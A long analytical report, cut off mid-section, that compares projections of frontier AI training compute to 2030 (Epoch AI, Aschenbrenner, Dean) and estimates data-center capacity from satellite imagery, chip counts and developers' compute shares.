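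Epoch AI left out synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training other models, but it did sketch how much compute such data might need. If a smaller model uses ten times its usual compute on each answer to improve quality, writing the dataset takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total roughly doubles. Reasoning training has since made the use of synthetic data less speculative. In 2025 Epoch cited an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material to train its R1 model in reasoning, and that the model generated trillions more during that training.

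Communication delay sets a limit because parts of training have to happen in order. Chips can process the examples within a batch at the same time, but the model must finish one batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers one after another. The shortest possible run is therefore

time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

With 60 million tokens in a batch, Epoch estimated a minimum time per layer of about 110 microseconds when only the chips in one server have to coordinate. At that speed, a nine-month training run could reach 6e31 FLOP. Coordinating many servers raises the time to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. Both limits are at least 35 times the size of a 2e29 FLOP run.

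Training across distant sites adds delays because the sites have to combine their results after every batch. On an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop around the United States, the signals take about 0.11 seconds per batch. That still allows 240 million batches in 300 days, far more than a run of 2e29 FLOP needs. The volume of data is a tighter limit. One high-end network switch would limit a 300-day run to about 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected several faster switches on each link by 2030, which would raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

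### The other projections

Two months before Epoch's report, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a much simpler projection. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter in his 2024 series of essays, multiplies the size of the largest training cluster by ten every two years:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
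| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner called his estimates "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations". Like Epoch, he arrived at 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but he used slower growth (3.2x a year) from an earlier start, so the match is partly luck.

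His power estimate is about 17 times Epoch's for the same multiple. He assumed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent through 2030, while Epoch assumed efficiency gains would lower that to about 0.43. He also needed 100 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch's 13 million or so. Epoch's longer training run explains part of that gap. Most of the rest is because he scaled up GPT-4's cluster, which he had converted to H100s at roughly their 16-bit speed, while Epoch assumed 8-bit training. By the rule of thumb, 100 million H100-equivalents could deliver 6e29 FLOP in 90 days, three times the 2e29 that his 10,000x implies. The "100 GW by 2030" figure for a 10,000x run therefore depends on assumptions about efficiency that Epoch would consider very pessimistic.

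Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a more detailed projection over a shorter period for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The yearly growth rate of 2.25x combines better chips (1.35x) with more of them (1.65x). He estimated the number of chips from packaging and memory capacity, assuming that factories would expand 2x a year but lose some of that gain because each generation of chips is harder to make.

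Dean and Epoch AI disagree about growth after 2027. Dean thought AI would by then use so much of TSMC's leading-edge capacity that growth in the number of chips would slow from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, total output of computing power would grow only 1.7x a year. Epoch AI found that wafer supply would do little to limit growth before 2030.

He was also much more cautious about the share of compute that goes into one model. He assumed that the scenario's leading company has 14% of the world's compute and uses 36% of that to train its model from April 2026 to March 2027. The model therefore gets 5% of the world's compute, about a fifth of Epoch's 26%.

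Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, follows up the 2024 report. It extends the trend of 4x to 5x growth a year to reach 1e29 FLOP by 2030, which it describes as 1,000 times the compute of "today's largest models". Together, those figures imply that the largest models of 2025 used about 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5e26, and a thousand times that would be 5e29. The 1e29 may only indicate an order of magnitude, but the projection differs fivefold depending on which figure a reader uses.

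The follow-up extends power growth of 2.1x a year to project that the largest run will need about 10 GW. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that training runs may have stopped getting longer and now take about two months. Past runs needed only 2.1x more power each year partly because they were also getting longer, so if that stops, power has to grow faster to keep compute on the same trend.

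A frontier run's share of the world's chips also limits growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run was using about 2.5% of installed computing power, which was growing 2.3x a year, and concluded that runs had room to grow faster than the total. As in the previous section's calculation, they can do so only for a limited time. If runs stay the same length, their share after five years reaches 40% if training compute grows 4x a year, and exceeds 100% if it grows 5x.

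The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), carries more institutional weight than any of these, with advisers from over 30 countries. It describes itself as a synthesis of existing research, and one of its writers works at Epoch AI. According to the report, progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or speed up sharply. The report is a good guide to what experts consider plausible, but a compute figure quoted from it is a separate estimate only if it comes from a separate calculation.

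| Projection | Main result | Independent of Epoch's 2024 report? |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents by about 2030 | Mostly. It came out first, but uses Epoch's data on chip prices |
| Dean (2025) | World stock up 10x by December 2027 | Partly. It has its own supply model, but takes trends in chip and power efficiency from Epoch |
| *AI in 2030* (2025) | 1e29 FLOP, about 10 GW | No. It has the same publisher and extends much the same trend |
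| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Progress could slow, continue or speed up | No new calculation. It summarises existing research |

Dean's projection is the most useful second opinion because he modelled chip supply separately. But he stopped at 2027, so there is no fully independent estimate of comparable detail for 2030.

### What is possible and what will happen

These projections also make different kinds of claim. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated what would be technically feasible, explicitly leaving out investment decisions. It calculated that the hardware for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long, and considered it "at least plausible" that someone would pay. It suggested that one sign of this would be a model such as GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year. It also noted that workers worldwide earn about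 $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace even a small part of their labor would justify enormous spending. This is a reason to expect investment if AI becomes that capable, but whether it will is a separate question.

A year later Epoch AI went further and said the most likely outcome was that present trends would mostly continue. Aschenbrenner was also making a prediction when he wrote that the industry was headed for trillion-dollar clusters, though he thought $100 billion or less might be enough for AI that matches human abilities. Dean considered his figures for chip production and ownership an informed forecast, but his figures for how a company would use its chips a best guess tied to the scenario.

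The difference affects what evidence would count against each claim. If the largest run of 2030 is 2e28 FLOP, the 2025 forecast will have been wrong, but the 2024 report could still be right that a run ten times larger was possible. OpenAI, for example, had enough compute for a much larger run when it trained GPT-5, but found a better use for that compute.

### How the projections have held up

The projections have done well on hardware, and their errors have mostly been underestimates. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025, and the growth rates in the previous section imply about 53 million for the end of 2026. From there, the stock has to grow only 1.9x in 2027 to reach the 100 million Dean expected, well below its recent pace. He also expected the leading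 company to average a million H100-equivalents during 2025. OpenAI went from roughly 390,000 to 1.74 million over the year, an average of about a million.

Aschenbrenner's table of worldwide investment lists about $500 billion for 2026, and he expected more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. Actual spending was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. His figure of tens of millions of H100-equivalents shipped in 2026 is consistent with the 33 million from the previous section.

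Epoch AI's 2024 range for chip production also looks sound. If the number of chips grows 30% to 100% a year and performance improves 44% a year, new computing power would grow between 1.9x and 2.9x a year. It has grown about 2.5x since 2024. But the projection of 30 GW for AI in the United States by 2030 looks too low. A worldwide stock of 53 million H100-equivalents would draw about 44 GW at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200. Some of those chips are outside the US and some aren't running yet, but at this rate the US should pass 30 GW well before 2030.

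Training runs are harder to score. One way is to start from the projected 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and divide by 4 for each earlier year. The answer depends on which part of 2030 the projection refers to, so the table gives results for both readings.

| Date | Path to 2e29 by the end of 2030 | Path to 2e29 by mid-2030 | Largest published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1e26 FLOP | 2e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
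| End of 2026 | 8e26 FLOP | 1.6e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (still Grok 4) |

In mid-2025 the largest run was 2.5 to 5 times the size given by the path. By the end of 2026 the path had overtaken the largest run, at least in the published figures. But the apparent standstill in the right-hand column is probably due more to missing disclosures about the closed models of 2026 than to a real one.

Dean's projections for training runs were more ambitious. He expected the leading company to finish a run of 1e27 FLOP in May 2025, one of 4e27 in February 2026 and one of 2e28 in March 2027. Grok 4 came out two months after the first of those dates and used half the compute he projected for that run. Dean counted 16-bit operations, so a company training in 8-bit would need about twice as many operations to match his figures. His hardware estimate was about right or too low, so if the largest runs are smaller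 than he projected, developers are putting a smaller share of their compute into any one model than he expected.

The growth rate needed to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 depends heavily on whether developers have done undisclosed training runs larger than Grok 4. If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the end of 2026, compute must grow 4.5x a year, somewhat faster than the trend of about 4x a year in Epoch's 2024 report. If a developer has kept up 4x a year since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 is about 4e27 FLOP, and 2.7x a year would be enough.

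## Counting the data centers under construction and turning them into compute

Counting data centers under construction can show whether anyone is building the sites that larger training runs would need, which extending a trend can't. The count works at least through early 2028, because the largest data centers take about two years to build and satellites can photograph them during construction. The largest site of late 2026 has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to train a model with almost 400 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days. The largest one under construction, due in 2028, would have about three times as many. Neither could provide the 10,000-fold rise in the best-known projections, which would take either larger sites than any now under construction or a training run spread over several sites.

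### Estimating a site's compute from the outside

Companies rarely publish the number of chips at a site, so researchers have to estimate it from other evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find candidate sites through company announcements, local news and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits provide details that images don't show, such as how many buildings the owner plans. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators usually need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity.

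The cooling units are the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. The power available to the computers is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

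Power estimates can then be converted into chip counts, most reliably for sites where the owner has disclosed the chips. One example is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) site in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes the 210 MW to be the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and counting each chip as about 2.5 H100s gives 278,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 cooling units, enough for about 200 MW, so the two methods roughly agree.

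Most owners disclose much less, so Epoch AI assumes that a site uses whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. A Google site that opened in early 2026 would have Google's own TPUs, while a Microsoft site from mid-2025 would have Nvidia's B200s. This assumption greatly affects the compute estimates, as the table of the five largest sites shows. The figures come from Epoch AI's late-2026 ranking, *Data centers*, and the last column divides compute by power.

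| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1.18 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1.24 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 0.79 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1.14 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1.21 million |

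New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has more power than OpenAI's Abilene site but less compute. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, which provide less compute per watt than Nvidia's recent chips.

Opening dates also involve some guesswork. When there is no better evidence, Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then. Some companies call a site "operational" from the day it first draws power, others from the day its chips are online.

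### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In tests against other evidence, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. For compute, Epoch gives a margin of error of a factor of 1.3 for record-setting sites and 1.5 for others, which it has studied less closely. The dates should be right to within three months for record-setting sites and six months for the rest. Errors of this size could easily put the last three sites in the table in the wrong order.

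Comparing several sources for one site can narrow the range of estimates. For Stargate Abilene, six estimates of total power ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for the site's eight buildings. Mistakes can still be large. When Epoch first looked at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and arrived at 1.5 GW for a single building. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW in April 2026, then halved this figure after a post by Oracle implied that far less was running.

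Estimates of future capacity are less certain because the chips may not exist yet. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that a Google site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 310,000 H100-equivalents by May 2027. By late July, Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) projected 816,000 for the second quarter of 2027, 2.6 times as many.

Independent checks are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite, but it sells its data instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its projections don't always match Epoch's. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* found that Epoch expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

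The database also covers only part of the world's AI compute, though the share has grown:

| Date | Sites covered | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 2026 | not stated | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%) |

The first row is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and the third from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of the increase came from finding and studying more sites, so the database's total doesn't measure how fast the world is building. Chip sales are a better measure of that, but site data is more useful for finding the largest amount of compute in one place, because Epoch looked for the biggest sites first. It may have missed a large one outside the United States, but the Chinese sites it has studied are much smaller. In November 2026 it estimated that a Huawei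 data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

### The largest sites so far

Which site is largest has changed often since Colossus 1, also in Memphis, opened with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figures up to May 2026 are from Epoch AI's June analysis, and the last two are more recent.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
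| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The entry for May 2026 is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), updated in October, put the site at only 536,000 H100-equivalents, which wouldn't have been a record in May.

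A straight line through the logarithms of the records up to May gives growth of 3.3x a year. To see how much the errors matter, Epoch AI randomly changed each site's size and date within the expected error and refitted the line 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

In June, Epoch expected the record to level off. No site would be much larger than Colossus 2, then due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 reached that size about two weeks early and has since grown by another third. The fitted line starts at 93,000 in August 2024, so for early December 2026 it gives

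93,000 × 3.3^2.3 ≈ 1.45 million

This almost exactly matches the latest estimate for Colossus 2, so the record hasn't leveled off yet. Epoch AI expected a third building to bring the site to 1.82 million in February 2027. If no other site overtakes it, the plateau would last about seven months instead of the fifteen that the June figures implied.

### The next record holders

The data centers that could set the next records are already under construction, and Epoch revised its estimates for several of them in the second half of 2026.

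| Site | Estimate in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million, October 2027 | none found |
| QTS Cedar Rapids (possibly Meta) | 3.5 million, November 2027 | 2.25 million, November 2027 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million, January 2028 | 4.14 million, January 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 0.89 million, February 2027 | 4.53 million, May 2028 |

Epoch AI cut its compute projection for QTS Cedar Rapids by more than a third but didn't change the completion date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the projection fell because the new estimate includes fewer of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips and adds 202,000 of its older B300s. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) now projects 510,000 H100-equivalents on 448 MW for the first phase. The second phase adds 1.74 million on another 685 MW, more than twice as much compute per megawatt. A late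 delivery of Rubin chips could therefore cut the site's compute sharply even if every building opened on time.

The first phase is also running slightly behind Epoch's forecast. In June, Epoch expected it to open in mid-November 2026, but in October many cars and trucks were still beside the finished buildings, a sign that workers were testing equipment. Epoch now expects it to open at the end of December, which would still match the developer's schedule of late 2026.

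Hyperion, in Louisiana, is still expected on the same date, with somewhat more compute than before. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) counts 1.6 GW of IT power there, far less than the 5 GW Meta says the cluster will have once complete. Epoch found no concrete evidence for 5 GW at the site, so that figure is best treated as an ambition.

Fairwater Wisconsin is now the largest planned site by both power and compute. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), one building was operating in July 2026, with a second due in February 2027. Microsoft has redesigned the rest of the site as nine more buildings. Their May 2028 completion date is an early-stage estimate, which assumes an average building time of two years from the ground preparation seen in May 2026.

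If these dates hold, the record will fall behind the trend. The fitted line reaches about 4 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, twice Goodnight's size, and about 8 million in May 2028, compared with 4.5 million at Fairwater Wisconsin. The record would grow about 2.2x a year from late 2026 to May 2028. Epoch wrote in June that it expected a return to the trend by early 2028, but its later estimates support that only loosely, since Hyperion would come closest at nearly 80% of the trend's value.

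### More compute from each watt

Converting a plan stated in gigawatts into compute requires a forecast of how much work chips will do per watt. One way to get it is to compare two records. The compute record has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3x a year. By September 2026 the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, which is 2^(12/10), or 2.3x a year. Dividing one by the other gives

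3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

Compute per watt therefore rises about 1.4x a year, though the simulated range for compute growth means it could be from 1.0x to 2.2x, even before allowing for errors in the power trend. The estimate is also rough because the power and compute records don't always belong to the same site. In the November version of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle had the most power, at 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 had more compute.

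The sites themselves provide a better check on how fast compute per gigawatt is growing. A gigawatt ran about 690,000 H100s in 2024 and runs about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in late 2026, an increase of about 1.3x a year. Hyperion is supposed to get 2.5 million per gigawatt in January 2028, which is an increase of about 1.5x a year from the opening of Colossus 1. A sensible middle value is 1.4x, but the gains come in jumps when a new generation of chips arrives, so a projection for a single year can be well off even if the average rate is right.

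### What one site could train

Take Colossus 2 at the 1.1 million H100-equivalents it had in June 2026. Suppose SpaceXAI used all of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% of the chips' 8-bit peak. That utilization is close to the 29% implied by the estimate for Grok 4. The run would deliver

1.1 million × 1.979e15 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.6e27 FLOP

This is about 280 times GPT-4's training compute but 11 times Grok 4's. The next table varies one or two assumptions at a time. All rows assume utilization at 30% of the peak for the number format used, and nine months means 270 days.

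| Site and run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 in June 2026, 8-bit, 100 days | 5.6e27 | 280x | 11x |
| Same, but 16-bit | 2.8e27 | 140x | 6x |
| Same as first row, but nine months | 1.5e28 | 760x | 30x |
| Nine months and 16-bit | 7.6e27 | 380x | 15x |
| Colossus 2 in late 2026, 8-bit, 100 days | 7.6e27 | 380x | 15x |
| Hyperion in 2028, 8-bit, 100 days | 2.1e28 | 1,060x | 43x |
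| Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, 8-bit, 100 days | 2.3e28 | 1,160x | 46x |
| Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, 8-bit, nine months | 6.3e28 | 3,100x | 125x |

Switching to 16-bit arithmetic halves the result in the table, but the real loss may be smaller because a run can reach a higher share of 16-bit's slower peak speed. Lee's figure for Fairwater Atlanta, which has 370,000 H100-equivalents, is 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at 16-bit speeds. That comes to about 1.5e27 FLOP in 90 to 100 days. Per chip, this is between the table's 8-bit and 16-bit results, and it implies that the run reaches nearly half of the 16-bit peak.

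Extending the training run to nine months raises the total 2.7-fold, but nine months is slightly longer than the 8.6 months at which a run stops being worthwhile. Even in nine months, the largest site under construction would deliver only about a third of the 2e29 FLOP needed to reach 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, so no single model is likely to use all of it. A data center's chips also don't necessarily form a single training cluster, even if all its servers are on one network.

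### How much planned capacity arrives, and when

A gigawatt figure can refer to capacity at any of four stages. Operating capacity has working chips. Capacity under construction is at a site where the land has at least been cleared and there is often a building. Contracted capacity has a signed agreement for power, space or chips, but may not have a building. Announced capacity may be only a target. Epoch's projections include a future site only if construction has started and the site has a good chance of being completed, so they leave out the last two stages.

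There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much announced capacity arrives late or never, but we can check near-term forecasts. The table compares Epoch's June 2026 forecasts for six of the largest sites with its estimates from late 2026.

| Site | Forecast in June 2026 | Operating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.02 million |
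| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by late June | 0.82 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million by mid-June | 0.77 million |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by mid-November | 0 |
| Total | 5.65 million | 4.85 million |

Four of the six sites reached their forecast size, though the later estimates don't show whether all four did so on time. The total was 14% below the forecast. If the first phase at Cedar Rapids opens at the end of December, the shortfall will drop to about 5%. That is a good record, but the forecasts covered only six months and most of the sites were already operating. Some of the differences are corrections to earlier estimates, not delays. Prometheus had the clearest delay. Epoch AI now expects the site to pass 1 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years later than it forecast in June.

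Fairwater Wisconsin shows how much worse forecasts can be over two years. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the site would use 3.3 GW by late 2027. Lee expected it to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by then, which by his own conversion takes about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Under the present plan, it will have about 0.9 million at the end of 2027, a quarter as many. The full site is now due in May 2028, at about 2.7 GW including cooling. Yet the first phase opened early, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*, so a first building opening on time is weak evidence that the rest of a site will too.

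Cancellations can also make the loss of capacity look larger than it is. OpenAI planned to expand Stargate Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project with Crusoe, the company that built the original site, so the world's planned capacity didn't shrink. Local opposition may have a more lasting effect. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has another site, has banned future data centers, and residents are fighting the project in Saline Township, Michigan.

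Building times may be getting longer too. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported in January that tracked sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. In July, Morgan Stanley cited a three-year construction time as one reason for raising its forecasts of capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX. The bank still expects capacity to grow from about 30 GW in 2025 to about 120 GW in 2028, according to the summary of its note in TMTPost's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*. That is growth of 1.6x a year in power, or 2.2x in compute with the annual efficiency gain of 1.4x. The AI portion could grow faster, because the gigawatt figures may include ordinary cloud servers.

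A delay to the whole buildout matters more than a delay at any one site, because extra capacity at one site tends to partly offset a shortfall at another. In the table, for example, Colossus 2's extra capacity made up for the shortfall at Prometheus. Late delivery of a new chip generation, or long waits for grid connections, would affect many sites at once. When compute grows 2.5x a year, a six-month delay to the whole buildout lowers the compute available on a given date by 37%, and a one-year delay lowers it by 60%.

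### OpenAI's plan for 30 gigawatts

OpenAI had about 0.2 GW of computing capacity in 2023 and 1.9 GW in 2025, and it plans to have 30 GW by 2030, as Converge Digest reported from a company graphic. The last step is a 16-fold rise in power. Five years of efficiency gains at 1.4x a year multiply the compute from each watt by 1.4^5, or 5.4, so OpenAI's compute would grow

(30 ÷ 1.9) × 5.4 ≈ 85x

OpenAI will have a mixture of old and new chips in 2030, as it did in 2025, so the efficiency gain should apply reasonably well to the whole fleet. The total rise in compute is 59x if efficiency improves by 1.3x a year, and 120x if it improves by 1.5x.

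An 85-fold rise over five years is 2.4x a year. OpenAI's electric power alone grew about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and its computing power grew 4.5x in 2025. The plan therefore implies a marked slowdown, to about the rate at which the world's AI chip capacity is growing. Training runs that started at Grok 4's size and grew at the plan's rate would reach about 4e28 FLOP in 2030, or 2,100 times GPT-4's training compute.

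Much of the 30 GW is also at an early stage. OpenAI committed to 10 GW in January 2025 and has identified more than 8 GW of it, but neither figure shows how much is under binding contract. The seven US Stargate sites have over 9 GW of planned capacity, including cooling, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. Epoch AI found activity at all seven and thought there was enough time to finish them by 2029. Abilene has since reached its full planned size on schedule. But five of the other sites, totaling about 8 GW, are due in the last quarter of 2028, and none had any operating capacity in April.

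A cautious projection would count only the 10 GW commitment and treat the other 20 GW as a target. OpenAI's compute would then grow 28-fold by 2030 instead of 85-fold. A 90-day training run of 2e29 FLOP at 40% utilization would use about 22% of the company's compute at 30 GW and about 66% at 10 GW.

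## Estimating how much of the capacity one training run can use

Judging whether OpenAI could realistically give 22% or 66% of its chips to one run means working out how developers divide up their compute. The calculation multiplies the world's operating chips by three fractions:

largest run = operating chips × developer's share × R&D share × largest run's share of R&D × FLOP per chip per year

R&D (research and development) here covers experiments as well as training. One H100-equivalent running all year at 40% utilization delivers about 2.5e22 FLOP. The formula uses a full year because the evidence for the last two fractions comes mostly from annual spending.

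Evidence from 2024 to 2026 suggests the largest run gets about 5% of a leading developer's compute for the year, the same as using roughly 2.5% of the world's chips for 90 days. This 2.5% is about a tenth of the 26% Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 report.

### The developer's share of the world's chips

The companies that own AI chips are mostly not the ones that train the leading models. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, while Google rents out many of its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each developer uses, regardless of who owns the chips. The last column below divides those estimates by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide.

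| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of world, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
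| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4–5% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's operating compute, according to Epoch AI. All five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, probably a little under half of the world's total. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating video, and running models from smaller developers.

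OpenAI's figure is one of the firmest because the company disclosed its power capacity. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 into chips and got 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is somewhat suspect because it comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

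The DeepMind figure involves the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business. Epoch guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, because businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud, and 57% of the other half:

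0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 2024 report based its 33% share for the best-supplied company on what Google owned. DeepMind, the part of Google that trains frontier models, had only 10% to 13% of the operating chips at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's share could also be higher than the table shows, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. It makes sense to leave these chips out when estimating training runs, since OpenAI probably can't reassign them to research.

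### Research and training, or serving customers

Developers rarely publish how they divide their chips, so the best evidence is how they divide their compute spending. The percentages below are R&D compute as a share of total compute.

| Developer | Period | R&D share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least 66% |
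| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% |

The OpenAI and 2025 Anthropic figures rely on press reports. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, from their IPO filings. Both had little revenue, so they needed few chips to serve customers, and their figures are therefore weak evidence about a company the size of OpenAI.

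Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the company's accounts to break down the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in six months of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27%, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, took up to another 7%, which leaves at least 66%. This remainder includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so some of it is ordinary inference.

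A company's total R&D expense is a poor proxy for its spending on R&D compute. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025 and $7.5 billion on cost of revenue, the expense of running its products. Only about $8 billion of the R&D expense was for compute, roughly half the company's compute bill. Dividing the total R&D expense by the sum of the two expenses would put R&D's share at 72%.

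The 2024 report assumed that one training run would use 80% of a developer's compute, leaving 20% for serving customers. Anthropic's share for paying customers in 2026 is at most 27%, which is not far from that 20%. The report's mistake was to treat all the other compute as available to a single run.

### The largest run's share of R&D

Most R&D compute goes to work that never appears in a model's training total. Developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and train models they don't release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared three companies:

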